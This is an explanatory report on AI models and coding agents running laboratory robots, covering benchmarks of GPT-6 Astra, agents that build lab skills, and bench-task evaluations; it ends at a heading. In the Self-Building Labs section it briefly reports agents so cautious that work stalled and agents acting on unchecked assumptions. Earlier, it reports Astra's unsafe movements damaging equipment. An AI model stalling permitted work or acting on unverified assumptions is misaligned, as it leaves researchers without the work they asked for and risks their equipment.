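A trained policy can supply some of the movement skill that Astra lacks. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robotics company Galbot compared direct and shared control, using 50 simulated runs on ten RoboDojo tasks. Under shared control, the trained policy π0.5 proposed 50 steps at a time, and Astra either accepted up to 15 of them or substituted a short correction. Shared control succeeded in 24 runs (48%), compared with 13 (26%) for Astra alone. Published results imply a success rate of about 16% for π0.5 alone on the same mix of tasks. Astra supplied only 14.4% of the movement steps, so occasional corrections were enough to make a large difference.

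*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra helped the robot control model π0.5 when it corrected the model's movements during a task, but not when it only gave subgoals. π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time by itself, 5.8% with subgoals from Astra, and 25.8% when Astra reviewed its movements four at a time.

However, a policy that doesn't suit the task can lower the success rate. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark mainly of picking up and placing objects with one arm, Galbot's researchers measured 98% success for Astra alone and 92% when it shared control with π0.5. Unlike the version of π0.5 used on RoboDojo, this one had not been trained on the test tasks. A laboratory with a new protocol is closer to the RoboLab case because it won't have a policy trained for that protocol.

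Astra has more trouble controlling fingers than grippers. Galbot had it control a simulated version of the H2 Plus's Sharpa hand and keep a cylinder turning at a set speed. Astra kept the cylinder close to its target angle 0.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on that task. With a rectangular block, Astra never lost its grip but turned the block too slowly. Keeping an object turning requires some fingers to let go and move while others hold on, and Astra rarely managed this. It would probably have the same problem rolling a tube between the fingers to read its label.

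To control a whole humanoid, Astra can choose where the body and hands should go while a trained controller handles balance. A simulated Unitree G1 completed 50 of 60 trials this way, including picking up objects and passing a carton between its hands. In another simulated test with a different trained controller, Astra failed to open a door wide enough to get through.

### Tests on real robots

Zhang and colleagues also tried Astra on real robot arms but stopped early because it repeatedly made unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt. Only one of the 33 trials they kept was a full success, and all three attempts to insert tubes failed. These trials are a selected sample, so 3% isn't a fair estimate of Astra's success rate, but the damage is still a serious problem.

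*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports better results from tests on eight real robots, during which an operator held an emergency stop. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects. It completed 9 of 23 trials that involved driving around and searching, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug. In their own real-robot tests, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra could reliably do simple picking and placing, but its overall success rate was 40%.

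The eight robots included a Unitree G1 with added hands. It picked up and dropped an object on a tabletop in two of three trials and walked to a target in all three, with the manufacturer's software controlling its legs. On another robot with five-fingered hands, Astra failed all three grasps at first, then succeeded in all three after people wrote grasping routines for it. Repeated attempts also heated one of the hands to 62 °C, the limit Astra had set for itself, which interrupted the work.

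The pattern on a real bench is similar to that in simulation. Astra can already move closed bottles and boxes around, but it cannot yet connect a plug or, presumably, seat a tube in a tight rotor.

### Delay and cost

The longest delays appeared when Galbot's researchers asked Astra to plan a simulated humanoid's steps in detail. Each plan contained 1,625 numbers, and a trained controller followed the plans. In the final attempt, 30 seconds of movement required 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each:

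250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s, or about 2.8 hours

Although the simulator paused the physics during every call, the robot ended 6.5 metres short of its goal. A planner trained for walking took about 0.08 seconds per plan and reached the goal in 13 seconds.

Handling objects is slow too. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that a standard RoboDojo run takes an average of 55 minutes of computing time, though the robot moves for at most 76 seconds. A protocol of 100 such tasks would take almost four days. On the real G1, a single handling trial lasted over an hour, and Astra spent about 90% of that time reasoning.

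Each call also resends earlier parts of the run, which uses a lot of tokens. In Galbot's RoboDojo test, direct control used 1,132 million tokens for 50 runs, and shared control used 625 million. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of about a dollar per million tokens. At that rate, a run cost $23 under direct control and $12 under shared control. Counting the failed runs, each success cost about $87 under direct control and $26 under shared control. These costs might be acceptable for a rare experiment but are far too high for routine pipetting.

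### Which laboratory steps can wait

A slow model can handle a step safely if nothing important changes while the robot stands still. Closed tubes stay in their rack, an instrument's settings don't change, and a balance with a stable load shows the same reading a minute later. A robot can therefore pause for a long time while carrying plates, loading an instrument or weighing dry, stable powders, if it can do these tasks at all.

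Living cells tolerate only short delays. In Kanda and colleagues' stem-cell trial, nine extra minutes in trypsin lowered scores. At 40 seconds a call, nine minutes would be enough for only 13 calls, fewer than the 19 Astra needed to pick up the scissors. Simpler decisions can be faster, and at eight seconds a call there would be time for 67. Evaporating solvents and thawing samples set similar time limits.

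Even that delay is too long for pouring. If liquid leaves a bottle at 5 ml per second, a delay of eight seconds adds 40 ml, and one of 40 seconds adds 200 ml. In a simulated kitchen where the clock kept running, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but acted about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. A robot needs to respond within a fraction of a second if it stumbles or a tube slips.

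Faster software can take over these steps while the general-purpose model makes the slower decisions. Astra could write a program that tilts the bottle, reads a scale many times a second and stops at the right weight, much as its piano program ran without further calls to the model. AI agents have also begun to write programs for real laboratory equipment. But somebody has to foresee which steps need a fast response, because there is no time to write a program once a tube starts to slip. Even if each call took only one second, a robot that relied on a call to the model to stop pouring would still add 5 ml too much.

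## AI agents that set up and operate laboratory equipment

A coding agent is a general-purpose AI model that writes, runs and corrects programs to reach a goal. Its programs handle steps that are too fast for the model itself, and they might also let laboratory equipment carry out procedures that the equipment's builders never prepared.

### Translating requests for one robot

The simplest use of such agents doesn't change what the robot can do. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that turn a scientist's plain-language instructions into a protocol for a liquid-handling robot, then check it for mistakes. The robot, Big Kahuna, belongs to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) reports that scientists and engineers there can spend weeks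 working out the steps of one experiment, and that AutoLabs correctly translated all five test experiments.

However, *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the robot fully carried out only two of the five. A person reviews each protocol before it runs, but even an expert missed errors such as omitted stirring speeds and caps assigned to the wrong plate. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the resulting protocols were less accurate than those the system produced on its own.

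### How an agent adds a new ability

Translation doesn't help when the equipment has no way to do a step. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a system that tries to add the missing ability itself. The researchers, based in Toronto and Amsterdam, built it on GPT-6 Astra, the model that did badly at precise movements when it controlled grippers directly. The system adds an ability in five steps.

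1. The user provides a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, and details of the devices and the commands they accept. The agent works out which abilities the experiment needs and which are missing.
2. The agent builds a digital twin of the laboratory.
3. It writes a skill, such as moving a plate into a sealer, and tests it in the twin.
4. It tries the skill on the real robot and uses cameras and force sensors to correct it.
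5. It saves the working skill as a program that runs without the model.

To build the twin, the agent first searches for an existing 3D model of each device. If it finds none, it builds one from simple shapes, using photographs and the manufacturer's documents, and adds moving parts such as doors. A camera on the robot's wrist then takes pictures from several positions, and the agent shifts the simulated equipment until the twin matches the pictures. The simulated devices accept the same commands as the real ones, so the agent can switch a program from the twin to the laboratory by changing only the address that receives the commands.

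The twin is accurate enough for carrying a plate across the room but not for fitting it into a tight holder, so the robot does the final placement by touch. It lowers the plate while measuring the force on its wrist. If the plate makes contact too early, the robot stops lowering it, nudges it sideways until the force drops, and then continues. Before letting go, it checks the plate's height and the contact force.

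The agent took too long to work all this out to control a chemical reaction in progress, so the saved program contains the movements, the expected sensor readings and some ways to recover from errors. The agent is called again only when conditions fall outside those the program covers. This suits problems such as a jammed plate, which don't change while the model works out a response.

### The quantum-dot experiment

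Bai and colleagues tested the whole process by making quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few billionths of a metre across that glow under ultraviolet light. The agent designed a screen that combined four amounts of a stabilising molecule, three amounts of a sulphur source and four levels of acidity. The resulting 48 recipes, with two wells for each, filled a 96-well plate.

The agent checked which pipettes and tips the liquid-handling robot had, wrote a program of 236 commands and ran it in a simulator. It then locked the program so that the robot would reject any altered version. After the liquid handling, an arm on a rail moved the plate through 19 stages. The arm took the plate to a machine that sealed it, set it down in a holder to regrip it by its short side, and loaded it into an optical reader. The reader kept the plate at 60 °C and measured it every hour for eight hours.

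The brightest wells were in the least acidic rows, and the best one was still getting brighter at the last measurement, which is consistent with growing crystals. This was a complete physical experiment with useful data, but the chemistry was already known, and the paper reports no second round in which the agent used the results to choose new recipes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can set up equipment than that it can do research.

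### Loading an instrument made for people

Loading a liquid chromatograph, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a mixture, was a harder test of handling. Its makers expected people to load it by hand. The user presses the front of a drawer to release a spring catch, pulls the drawer out, puts a plate in the holder and pushes the drawer shut.

The researchers had attached magnets to the drawer and the gripper so that the robot could pull the drawer open. During the trials, the magnets separated before the drawer was fully open, and the force readings showed a sudden loss of load. The agent changed its approach. After pressing the drawer inward by 8 mm and starting the pull with the magnets, the robot now turned its gripper downward, hooked one finger behind the front panel and pulled.

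The plate had only 0.19 mm of clearance on each side in the tighter direction. The twin also showed that fully opening the gripper would make a finger hit the panel, so the robot opened each finger by 1 mm before lifting away. The final program had 28 arm movements and four gripper actions. Bai and colleagues report no success rate for repeated loadings, so it's unclear whether the robot could do this every day.

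### Making a missing part

In another demonstration, the laboratory had a device for stirring and illuminating vials but no holder to keep them in place. The agent designed a holder with three openings and sent the design to a 3D printer. A robot arm lifted the finished part from the printer and installed it.

The twin had predicted where the holder would be after printing. A picture from the wrist camera put it 11.64 mm away along one horizontal axis and 3.94 mm along the other, so the total horizontal error was

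√(11.64² + 3.94²) ≈ 12.3 mm

The holder's slot had 0.25 mm of clearance on each side, about a fiftieth of that error. The robot used the picture to correct its grip, took another picture above the slot, then inserted the holder by feel and pressed it down with its closed gripper. A second arm handed over a vial that somebody had already prepared, and the liquid swirled as intended when the motor started. The example is small, but research laboratories often need a simple part that nobody sells, and they usually have to wait for someone with the right skills to make it.

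### Learning the plumbing in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam work used RoboChem-Flex, an existing platform that runs chemical reactions by pumping small packets of liquid through a lit tube. The researchers gave the agent the platform's published description, photographs, videos and basic device commands, but withheld its control software and standard workflows. The agent built a digital twin and a model of the 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes.

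The agent needed to predict when each packet would reach the end of the tube. In its model, a packet arrives once the pump has moved a fixed volume *D*, so at a steady flow rate *q* the travel time is *t* = *D*/*q*. Measurements gave *D* = 3,923 µl for the reactor, which gives a predicted travel time of 302 seconds at 13 µl per second. Pausing the pump adds the length of the pause to the travel time. In twelve tests that the agent had not used to fit the model, the predictions were within 1.4 seconds of the measured times.

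These tests used plain solvent with the lamp off. The agent then ran ten reactions, seven of which could be compared. Their product scores ranged only from 0.30 to 0.36, and the agent ran each recipe once, so the differences are weak evidence of which recipe is best. The timing model is the more convincing result. It lets the agent plan a new pumping schedule without trying every version on the real machine.

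### What people did, and what was only simulated

Besides choosing the goal, people did several jobs in the real demonstrations:

- They made the stock solutions and pipetted them into the plate that supplied the liquid handler.
- They approved the experimental plan before the robots started.
- They supplied facts that the sensors couldn't show, such as how far a needle should descend into a vial.
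- They settled disputes when agents kept sending each other conflicting messages.

The agents sometimes acted on assumptions they should have checked, and at other times were so cautious that work stalled. Some devices failed without reporting an error. Bai and colleagues don't count the interventions or compare the total human effort with that of an ordinary engineering team. They say the next step is to measure whether the system reduces this effort. Their central promise, that researchers can state a goal instead of programming machines, is plausible but not yet proven.

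Several of the most ambitious demonstrations ran only in simulation. In one, two arms filled and moved a rack of six vials, and a mobile manipulator carried it to another workstation. In another, the agent compared 10,000 combinations of equipment position and grip angle for a sealed glovebox. In the largest, a mobile robot carried a sample through a building, using a lift, to a shared instrument. Moving between rooms is one of the main reasons to want a mobile robot, but this part hasn't been tried on real hardware.

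### One bottle cap in two laboratories

*WetRobo* (September 2026) provides a clearer test of whether a coding agent can adapt to a new place. Oikawa, Endo and colleagues assembled a kit with a small robot arm, common biology equipment, basic control code, written rules and 15 recorded demonstrations of each task. They gave it to a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with instructions as short as "Lift the bottle cap."

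| | Lab X | Lab Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 2 | 3 |
| Gripper | String-driven research model | Arm maker's own model |
| Time to first grasp of the cap | 62 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Tokens used for the cap | 41.4 million | 23.0 million |
| Cap, coding agent | Removed | Removed |
| Cap, policy trained in Lab X | Removed | Failed |
| Incubator door, coding agent | Opened | Stayed shut |

In Lab Y, the agent found the cap by looking for a white shape above the pink liquid in the bottle. It then moved the arm slightly along each of three axes and measured how far the picture shifted. For small movements, the relationship is roughly

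Δ*image* = *J* × Δ*position*

where *J* is a table of numbers that the agent gets from the test movements. If moving 1 mm to the right shifts the picture by 4 pixels, for example, a 20-pixel error calls for a 5 mm correction. A single picture gives only two such measurements, one across and one up, which isn't enough to work out movement in three directions. Pictures from a second camera supply the rest.

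The agent closed the gripper three times without catching the cap. It then changed the arm's angle and tried again. This time the jaws stopped short of their commanded position because the cap was between them. The cap came off after three twists.

The trained policy was Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained further on 25 demonstrations from Lab X. Its failure in Lab Y shows how badly a policy can perform with a new gripper, new camera positions and different lighting. But the comparison favoured the coding agent, which could experiment in Lab Y for most of an hour, while the policy received no new training there. An hour of local demonstrations might have enabled the policy to work there, although a biologist or engineer would have had to record them.

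Opening the incubator door took more work. In Lab X, the agent misjudged the door's angle when it relied on shadows, but succeeded after switching to depth measurements. It also learned to test its grip by pulling the handle 5 mm before opening the door. With the finished program, the robot repeated the task in 3 minutes 27 seconds. In Lab Y, the agent stopped before touching the door because it couldn't line up the gripper reliably from the head camera.

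Oikawa and colleagues tested one agent and let it adapt to each task once in each place, so its success rate from a fresh start is unknown. The cost is also high for an action that takes a person seconds. At a dollar per million tokens, roughly the price in some of the Astra tests, unscrewing the two caps would have cost about $41 and $23. The hour of adaptation makes sense only if the robot will reuse the program many times or nobody is around to do the job.

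### Learning from repeated attempts

Agents can improve a skill much faster if the robot can reset the equipment and score each attempt without help. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents first built the reset and scoring programs with human guidance. They then improved the robots' policies on their own, reaching 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie.

That figure allows up to eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot with a 40% chance of success on each would succeed within nine attempts about 99% of the time (1 − 0.6⁹). The real attempts weren't independent, because the robot could respond to its previous mistake, but the calculation shows how much retries can help. Retries work when the robot is handling a pin, but not after it has spilled a sample. In the same study, all three agents learned to push a T-shaped block into place in a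 simulator, but two of them failed on the real robot.

Using eight robots instead of one cut the time to learn the block task from about five hours to two. However, the agents used disproportionately more tokens because they spent longer reading each other's work.

*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied learning from experience to preparing solutions. Its agent saves lessons about movements, plans and safety, then looks up relevant ones before the next job. For pouring, the agent adjusted a human-designed controller that sets the wrist's speed from a balance reading and stops early to allow for liquid that hasn't reached the balance yet. For instance, if 2 g usually arrives after the stop, a 20 g pour should stop at 18 g.

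After 40 practice pours of water, the average error was 0.083 g, compared with 0.133 g for a controller tuned by hand. Each average comes from only three test pours, but in a larger test with water, sugar solution and olive oil, 41 of 43 pours were within 0.2 g of the target. The agent's slowness did no harm because it never had to react during a pour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on skills and safety rules written by people, which may limit it when a task requires an unfamiliar movement.

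### What would carry over to a humanoid

None of these robots was a humanoid. Most were arms with simple grippers, and some of the equipment had no arm. But much of the agents' work doesn't depend on the robot's body, so a humanoid could use the same experimental plans, liquid-handling programs and instrument models. It would also benefit from knowing that a certain drawer needs an 8 mm push before it opens.

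The movement programs would need much more rewriting. Even between the two WetRobo laboratories, the agent wrote different checks for holding a cap, because only one gripper could measure how hard it was gripping. A two-jawed gripper also gives a single, easily understood reading of how far it has closed, which a hand with 20 joints doesn't. Fingertip sensors could provide better information, but the agent would first have to learn to interpret it. Putting simple grippers on a humanoid would preserve more of the existing code.

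Standing on legs also makes precise placement harder. If a humanoid leans by a tenth of a degree at the ankles, a hand one metre above them moves by about 1.7 mm, nine times the clearance in the chromatograph's plate holder. The robot would also have to find its exact position again after every walk, whereas the position of an arm on a rail is always roughly known. Cameras and touch corrected a 12 mm error with the vial holder, but the holder and the robot's base were both still. A humanoid might need to brace itself against the bench to stay steady enough.

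With two capable hands, a humanoid could change its grip on a plate without setting it down and, if its fingers were strong enough, open the drawer without magnets. It might also make the stock solutions that people prepared for the quantum-dot experiment. An agent would first have to develop separate skills for opening a jar, scooping powder, weighing it, adding water and mixing. If each skill took about an hour to develop, as the one for the bottle cap did, the first solution would take most of a working day, but later ones could be much quicker.

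## How robots perform on laboratory bench tasks

A humanoid making its own stock solution would first have to weigh out a powder, which is much harder for a robot than carrying plates between instruments. Powders clump or slide off the spatula, clear glass is hard to see, and narrow openings leave little room for error. The coding agent in WetRobo took about an hour to work out how to handle even a bottle cap. A robot can also perform every movement smoothly and still spoil the experiment by measuring the wrong amount. Several research groups published benchmarks for this kind of work in 2026, and most of these benchmarks are simulated.

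### Weighing 0.85 grams of powder

*Labimus* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated organic chemistry laboratory for humanoids. Its longest task is to weigh out 0.850 g of powder to within 0.001 g, following seven steps from a written laboratory procedure. The robot has to open the balance's glass door twice and close it once, place a small tray called a weighing boat on the pan, press the tare button to zero the display, pick up a spatula, and add the powder.

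Suppose the robot does all this but tips in 0.856 g. It has completed the movements, but its error is six times the tolerance. To correct it, the robot would have to remove between 5 and 7 mg of powder, which shouldn't go back in the bottle because it might contaminate the rest. If the robot records the true weight, a chemist can sometimes compensate for the error by dissolving the powder in 100.7 ml of water instead of 100 ml.

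Errors that don't appear on the display are more dangerous. If 20 mg of powder lands on the pan beside the boat, the balance can read 0.850 g while the boat holds only 0.830 g, and the solution will be 2.4% too weak. Failing to press the tare button could cause a much larger error. If the boat weighs 0.300 g, a robot that stops when the display reaches 0.850 g will have added only 0.550 g of powder, about a third too little. Someone might later blame the chemistry for a poor result that the missed tare caused.

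Household tests rarely measure precision errors, because a task like putting a mug on a shelf is either done or not done. Labimus therefore scores completion and precision separately. It also gives credit for each step of the weighing procedure. Adding the right amount of powder earns 35% of that credit, so a robot could earn the other 65% without producing a usable sample.

### Doors and buttons

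The robot in Labimus is a simulated Tianyi 2.0, a humanoid upper body with two arms and five-fingered hands. Wu and colleagues trained three policies on 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each task. Two of them, ACT and Diffusion Policy, learned only from these, while π0, the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, had already been trained on other robot data. Each policy attempted each task 150 times.

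| Simulated task | ACT | Diffusion Policy | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the balance door | 56.7% | 49.3% | 47.3% |
| Close the balance door | 24.7% | 6.7% | 40.7% |
| Press the tare button | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |

The team also tested ACT on placing the weighing boat. It got the boat onto the pan in 8 of 150 attempts, and 5 of those 8 placements were within the required 15 mm of the centre. Wu and colleagues conclude that policies can complete laboratory tasks and still miss the tolerances that an experiment needs. That is very likely true, but their evidence so far is limited to three placements outside the tolerance. With just eight completed placements, the true share within tolerance could plausibly be from about 31% to 86%.

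Labimus does not yet report scores for picking up the spatula, adding the powder or the full seven-step procedure, so it does not show how close a humanoid would come to the 0.001 g tolerance.

Other benchmarks give very different results for buttons. In *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot arm pressed a device's button in all 120 attempts. In *LabDex* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real arm with a five-fingered hand turned on a heater in only 6 of 50 attempts with the best policy. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hand failed because its policy had no touch sensing. The policy in *LabVLA* had none either, so the size of the button, the shape of the hand and the training probably matter too.

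Pressing a button needs only one firm point of contact, which a closed gripper can supply more easily than a finger with several joints. A laboratory could also avoid button presses by using instruments that accept commands from a computer. This wouldn't help in every laboratory, but it would be much easier than waiting for robotic fingers to improve.

### Real glassware

LabDex is especially useful because its main tests took place on a real bench. The robot was a Franka arm, a common research model, fitted with a hand with 12 controllable joints. An operator wearing a motion-capture glove recorded 200 demonstrations of each task. The researchers trained ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0.5 on these recordings and tested each policy 50 times on each of 26 basic skills.

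π0.5 did best, with an average success rate of 57%, compared with 34% for ACT and 2% for Diffusion Policy. Its results depended heavily on the object.

| Skill | Average for π0.5 | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 46% | 200 ml beaker, 100% | Graduated cylinder or weighing funnel, 4% |
| Place | 92% | Weighing funnel on the table, 100% | Round flask on a heater, 78% |
| Insert | 30% | Glass rod in a rack, 52% | Funnel on a flask, 20% |
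| Pour | 66% | Water between beakers, 94% | Salt into a flask, 26% |
| Press | 12% | Heater button, 12% | Same task |
| Shake | 88% | Test tube, 88% | Same task |
| Stir | 46% | Beaker with a glass rod, 46% | Same task |

Placing objects was easier than picking them up because the robot started with the object in its hand and usually had a large area to put it in. Small errors in hand position mattered more with thin objects because there was little to hold. The robot picked up a test tube in only 6% of attempts and returned one to its rack in 26%.

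The scores for later steps also assume that the earlier steps succeeded. Before testing a skill from the middle of a task, the researchers replayed the earlier movements so that everything was in the right place. With the graduated cylinder already in its hand, π0.5 poured water from it into a flask in 78% of attempts. When it had to pick up the cylinder first, it never reached the pouring step in 50 attempts. The 78% is a fair measure of pouring, but the second result is more relevant to whether the robot can complete the whole task.

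More demonstrations helped a lot. On one task, π0.5 succeeded 30% of the time with 50 demonstrations, 34% with 100 and 100% with 200. If each demonstration takes a minute to record, 200 take over three hours. That is reasonable for a task a laboratory does every day, but not for one it does once.

Some of this learning carries over to new objects. After training on six grasping tasks, π0.5 picked up an unfamiliar 100 ml beaker in 96% of attempts and a reagent bottle in 20%, but never picked up a three-necked flask. A laboratory that standardised its glassware could therefore get more use from the same recordings, though research often requires a non-standard vessel.

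### Making demonstrations go further

Simulation could reduce the number of demonstrations that people have to record. *Pipette* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 simulated biomedical tasks, such as handling tubes, opening lids and placing objects in instruments. Operators recorded 30 demonstrations of each task. Software replayed them with changes to the lighting, camera position, speed and robot movements, then kept only the successful replays.

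With the extra examples, the average success rate of SmolVLA, a small open VLA, rose from 40.4% to 71.8%. π0 improved much less, from 37.3% to 44.1%. Performance improved in 26 of the 36 combinations of three policies and 12 tasks. The method worked less reliably for ACT on tasks that involved close contact and precise placement.

A small change to a movement through open space usually does no harm, but the same change near a tight slot can cause a collision. Software can reject the failed replays, but if most of them fail, few useful examples are left. To determine success, the software checks only the positions of objects and the states of instruments, so it wouldn't detect that a robot had contaminated a sample during the task.

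A robot's score in simulation may not predict how well it will perform on a real bench. LabDex includes simulated versions of some of its tasks, for which the researchers trained on 50 demonstrations instead of 200. π0.5 picked up the round-bottomed flask in 56% of simulated attempts but only 12% of real ones, despite the smaller training set in simulation. When it started with a beaker in hand and had to place it on a balance, it succeeded in 2% of simulated attempts and at least 90% of real attempts with each of two beakers.

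### Pouring without a view of the liquid

LabVLA's policy had an average success rate of 71.1% across six simulated tasks, the highest of the nine policies tested, but succeeded in only 43.3% of pouring attempts. When Ren and colleagues changed the objects or their surroundings, its average fell only slightly, to 70.0%, but its pouring success rate fell to 34.2%. No policy reached 50% on pouring. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 put beakers on a heater in 99.2% of attempts but never completed a pour.

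Heating and carrying leave more room for error than pouring, since a beaker can stand anywhere within a fairly large area. In pouring, a slightly wrong tilt can cause a spill, and the policy received no measurement of the liquid level. Its laboratory training examples also didn't show liquid flowing realistically. The software that made them represented the liquid as a coloured shape inside a vessel and moved the shape to the other vessel once the pour had succeeded. A policy can learn from these examples where to hold a beaker and how far to tilt it, but not how to slow down as the other vessel fills.

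In LabDex, a robot succeeded in 94% of its attempts to pour between real beakers, but it started with the beaker in its hand and didn't have to pour an exact amount, which many protocols require. To measure 10 ml of water to within 1%, a robot can be off by only 0.1 ml, or about two drops. Cameras are a poor way to judge this because clear liquids and glass are hard to make out in images.

LabEvolver's accurate pours showed that a balance is better than vision for measuring poured liquid. Robots may therefore learn to pour accurately sooner by reading instruments than by watching the liquid, as people do.

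### Choosing the right object

A robot can do more damage by handling the wrong vessel than by dropping the right one, because a drop is easy to notice. In one LabDex test, π0.5 picked up a 200 ml beaker every time when it was alone on the bench. Success fell to 42% with a graduated cylinder next to it, and to zero with a 100 ml beaker there instead. Real benches are full of similar containers, often told apart only by a handwritten label.

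The weighing tests in *Labference* separate choosing the right object from moving it. In simulation, a sample sat on a balance, and the robot had to add one of four weights (10, 20, 50 or 100 g) to reach a target. It had to release the weight, and the reading had to stay within 1 g of the target for three seconds. This tolerance is a thousand times as wide as the one for powder in Labimus.

| Controller | Attempts | Chose the right weight | Completed the task |
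|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 8 (16%) |
| GR00T N1.5 | 50 | 9 (18%) | 4 (8%) |
| GPT-driven system | 10 | 10 (100%) | 8 (80%) |

The trained policies did no better than chance, since picking one of the four weights at random would be right 25% of the time. Both had trained on 180 demonstrations of the task. They had learned to move weights but apparently not to use the balance reading to choose one. Observers noticed them picking the same weight repeatedly even when the required amount changed. When the balance read 170 g and the target was 180 g, for example, π0.5 added the 100 g weight and GR00T N1.5 added the 50 g weight.

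When π0.5 chose the right weight, it completed 8 of 10 attempts, the same as the GPT-driven system. So in this small sample, the GPT-driven system's whole advantage came from choosing the right weight. In that system's two failures, the weight slipped or fell from the robot's grasp.

The comparison is rough because the systems were tested on different sets of starting conditions, and the GPT figures come from the investigators' own summaries. With ten attempts, a measured success rate of 80% is consistent with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The GPT-driven system needed about 30 minutes of computing per attempt to produce 50 seconds of movement, and the simulator paused while it computed. The Labference team plans to test shared control, in which an agent makes the choice and a trained policy moves the weight.

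*BEAKER* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 AI models on 1,000 questions about real laboratory images and videos, without using a robot. Experts in chemistry and embodied AI wrote and checked all the questions. For some questions, a model had to mark where a robot should grip an object or draw a path for the robot to follow. For others, it had to identify equipment, judge whether a setup was safe or put the steps of an experiment in order.

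The models could follow the broad course of an experiment in a video, but they were much worse at locating the exact part to touch, planning a workable path and recognising details of equipment and materials. Models built for science or chemistry did not consistently beat general-purpose ones. Chemistry knowledge may help a model decide to close a stopcock (a small tap on glassware), but the robot still has to find the handle.

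BEAKER probably underestimates what a model could do with a robot, because the model answers each question once and can't move the camera for a better view. The printed examples come from GPT-5.4, which is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the newest models may do better. But a correct answer about where to grip a flask doesn't show that a robot could lift it.

### Humanoids in real laboratories

Some laboratories already have humanoid robots. Biocev, a biomedical research centre near Prague, has a Unitree robot, and the drug company Insilico Medicine has a humanoid called Supervisor. It isn't clear how much laboratory work either robot does without an operator.

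Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China worked on both Labimus and LabDex, which provide more detailed results. People controlled the robots remotely to record demonstrations for training, but the trained policies controlled them during the tests. The Labimus humanoid has been tested only in simulation, though Wu and colleagues plan to test it on real equipment. LabDex used real equipment, but its robot was a single arm on a bench.

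Argonne's RoSA project, which will train robots on recordings of scientists, is still mostly a plan, and its robots may not be humanoids.

None of these projects has shown a humanoid completing a whole experiment alone. LabDex has the most complete test on real equipment, a seven-step procedure for adding salt to a flask through a funnel. The salt was already in a second funnel, used for weighing, so the robot didn't have to measure it. In 50 attempts under the control of π0.5, the robot picked up the first funnel 27 times but placed it on the flask only once. In that attempt, it also added the salt and put the weighing funnel back on the table, but failed to remove the first funnel from the flask. With ACT or Diffusion Policy, the robot never got past picking up the first funnel.

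Non-humanoid robots have done better. The two-armed robot that removed dye from wastewater worked without help, and Maholo has cultured cells using stored programs. Both had human-like arms at a bench, so a humanoid could probably repeat their work with similar tools and preparation. A harder test would be to give a humanoid an unfamiliar protocol and ordinary glassware, then check the amounts it measured as well as its movements.

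## Reliability over long procedures

π0.5 never completed LabDex's salt procedure, which has only seven steps. Many protocols have 50 or more, so even a much better robot would seldom finish one unless it could fix its own mistakes.

### How errors add up

Suppose a robot completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, and the result of one step doesn't affect the next. It completes the first two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and the whole procedure with probability

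*P* = *p*ⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time finishes ten steps 82% of the time, 50 steps 36% of the time and 100 steps 13% of the time. To finish 50 steps 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each step 99.8% of the time, or fail about once in 475 steps.

Recovery changes these numbers a great deal. Let *c* be the share of failures that the robot notices and can retry. An attempt then succeeds with probability *p*, fails in a way the robot can retry with probability (1 − *p*)*c*, and otherwise ruins the step. After a failure it can retry, the robot is back where it started, so its chance *s* of eventually completing the step is

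*s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*cs*

Solving for *s* gives

*s* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If *p* is 0.98 and *c* is 0.9, *s* is 0.98/0.982, or 0.998, and the robot finishes 50 steps about 90% of the time. It rarely needs many attempts at a step, so it would still finish 89% of the time with only one retry allowed per step.

| Success per attempt | 50 steps, no recovery | Half of failures retried | 90% of failures retried |
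|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7% | 58% |
| 98% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 88% | 98% |

A clumsy robot that catches nine in ten of its mistakes therefore finishes more often (58% of the time) than a fairly skilled one that catches none (36%).

### When a retry doesn't help

Both formulas treat attempts as independent, but real failures often share a cause, such as a worn fingertip or a bumped camera. A robot that succeeded at 99.5% of steps on nine days out of ten and 84.5% on the tenth would still average 98%. Without recovery, it would finish 50 steps about 70% of the time. The first formula gives 36%, which is too pessimistic because most of this robot's failures fall on the bad days. The recovery formula could be too optimistic, since a robot with a bumped camera will probably miss again when it retries.

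Steps can also affect each other directly. If a robot leaves a plate slightly crooked in its holder, the next pipetting step becomes harder even though the placement looked successful.

A robot cannot fix some laboratory errors by retrying, such as spilling a sample or adding too much acid to a flask. Suppose five of the 50 steps allow no retries and the other 45 have a *c* of 0.9. The chance of finishing drops from 90% to 82%, and errors in those five steps ruin slightly more runs than errors in the other 45 combined. A laboratory can make some of these steps repeatable by reserving part of the sample, though a piece of tissue from a patient may be too small for this.

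### Errors that nobody notices

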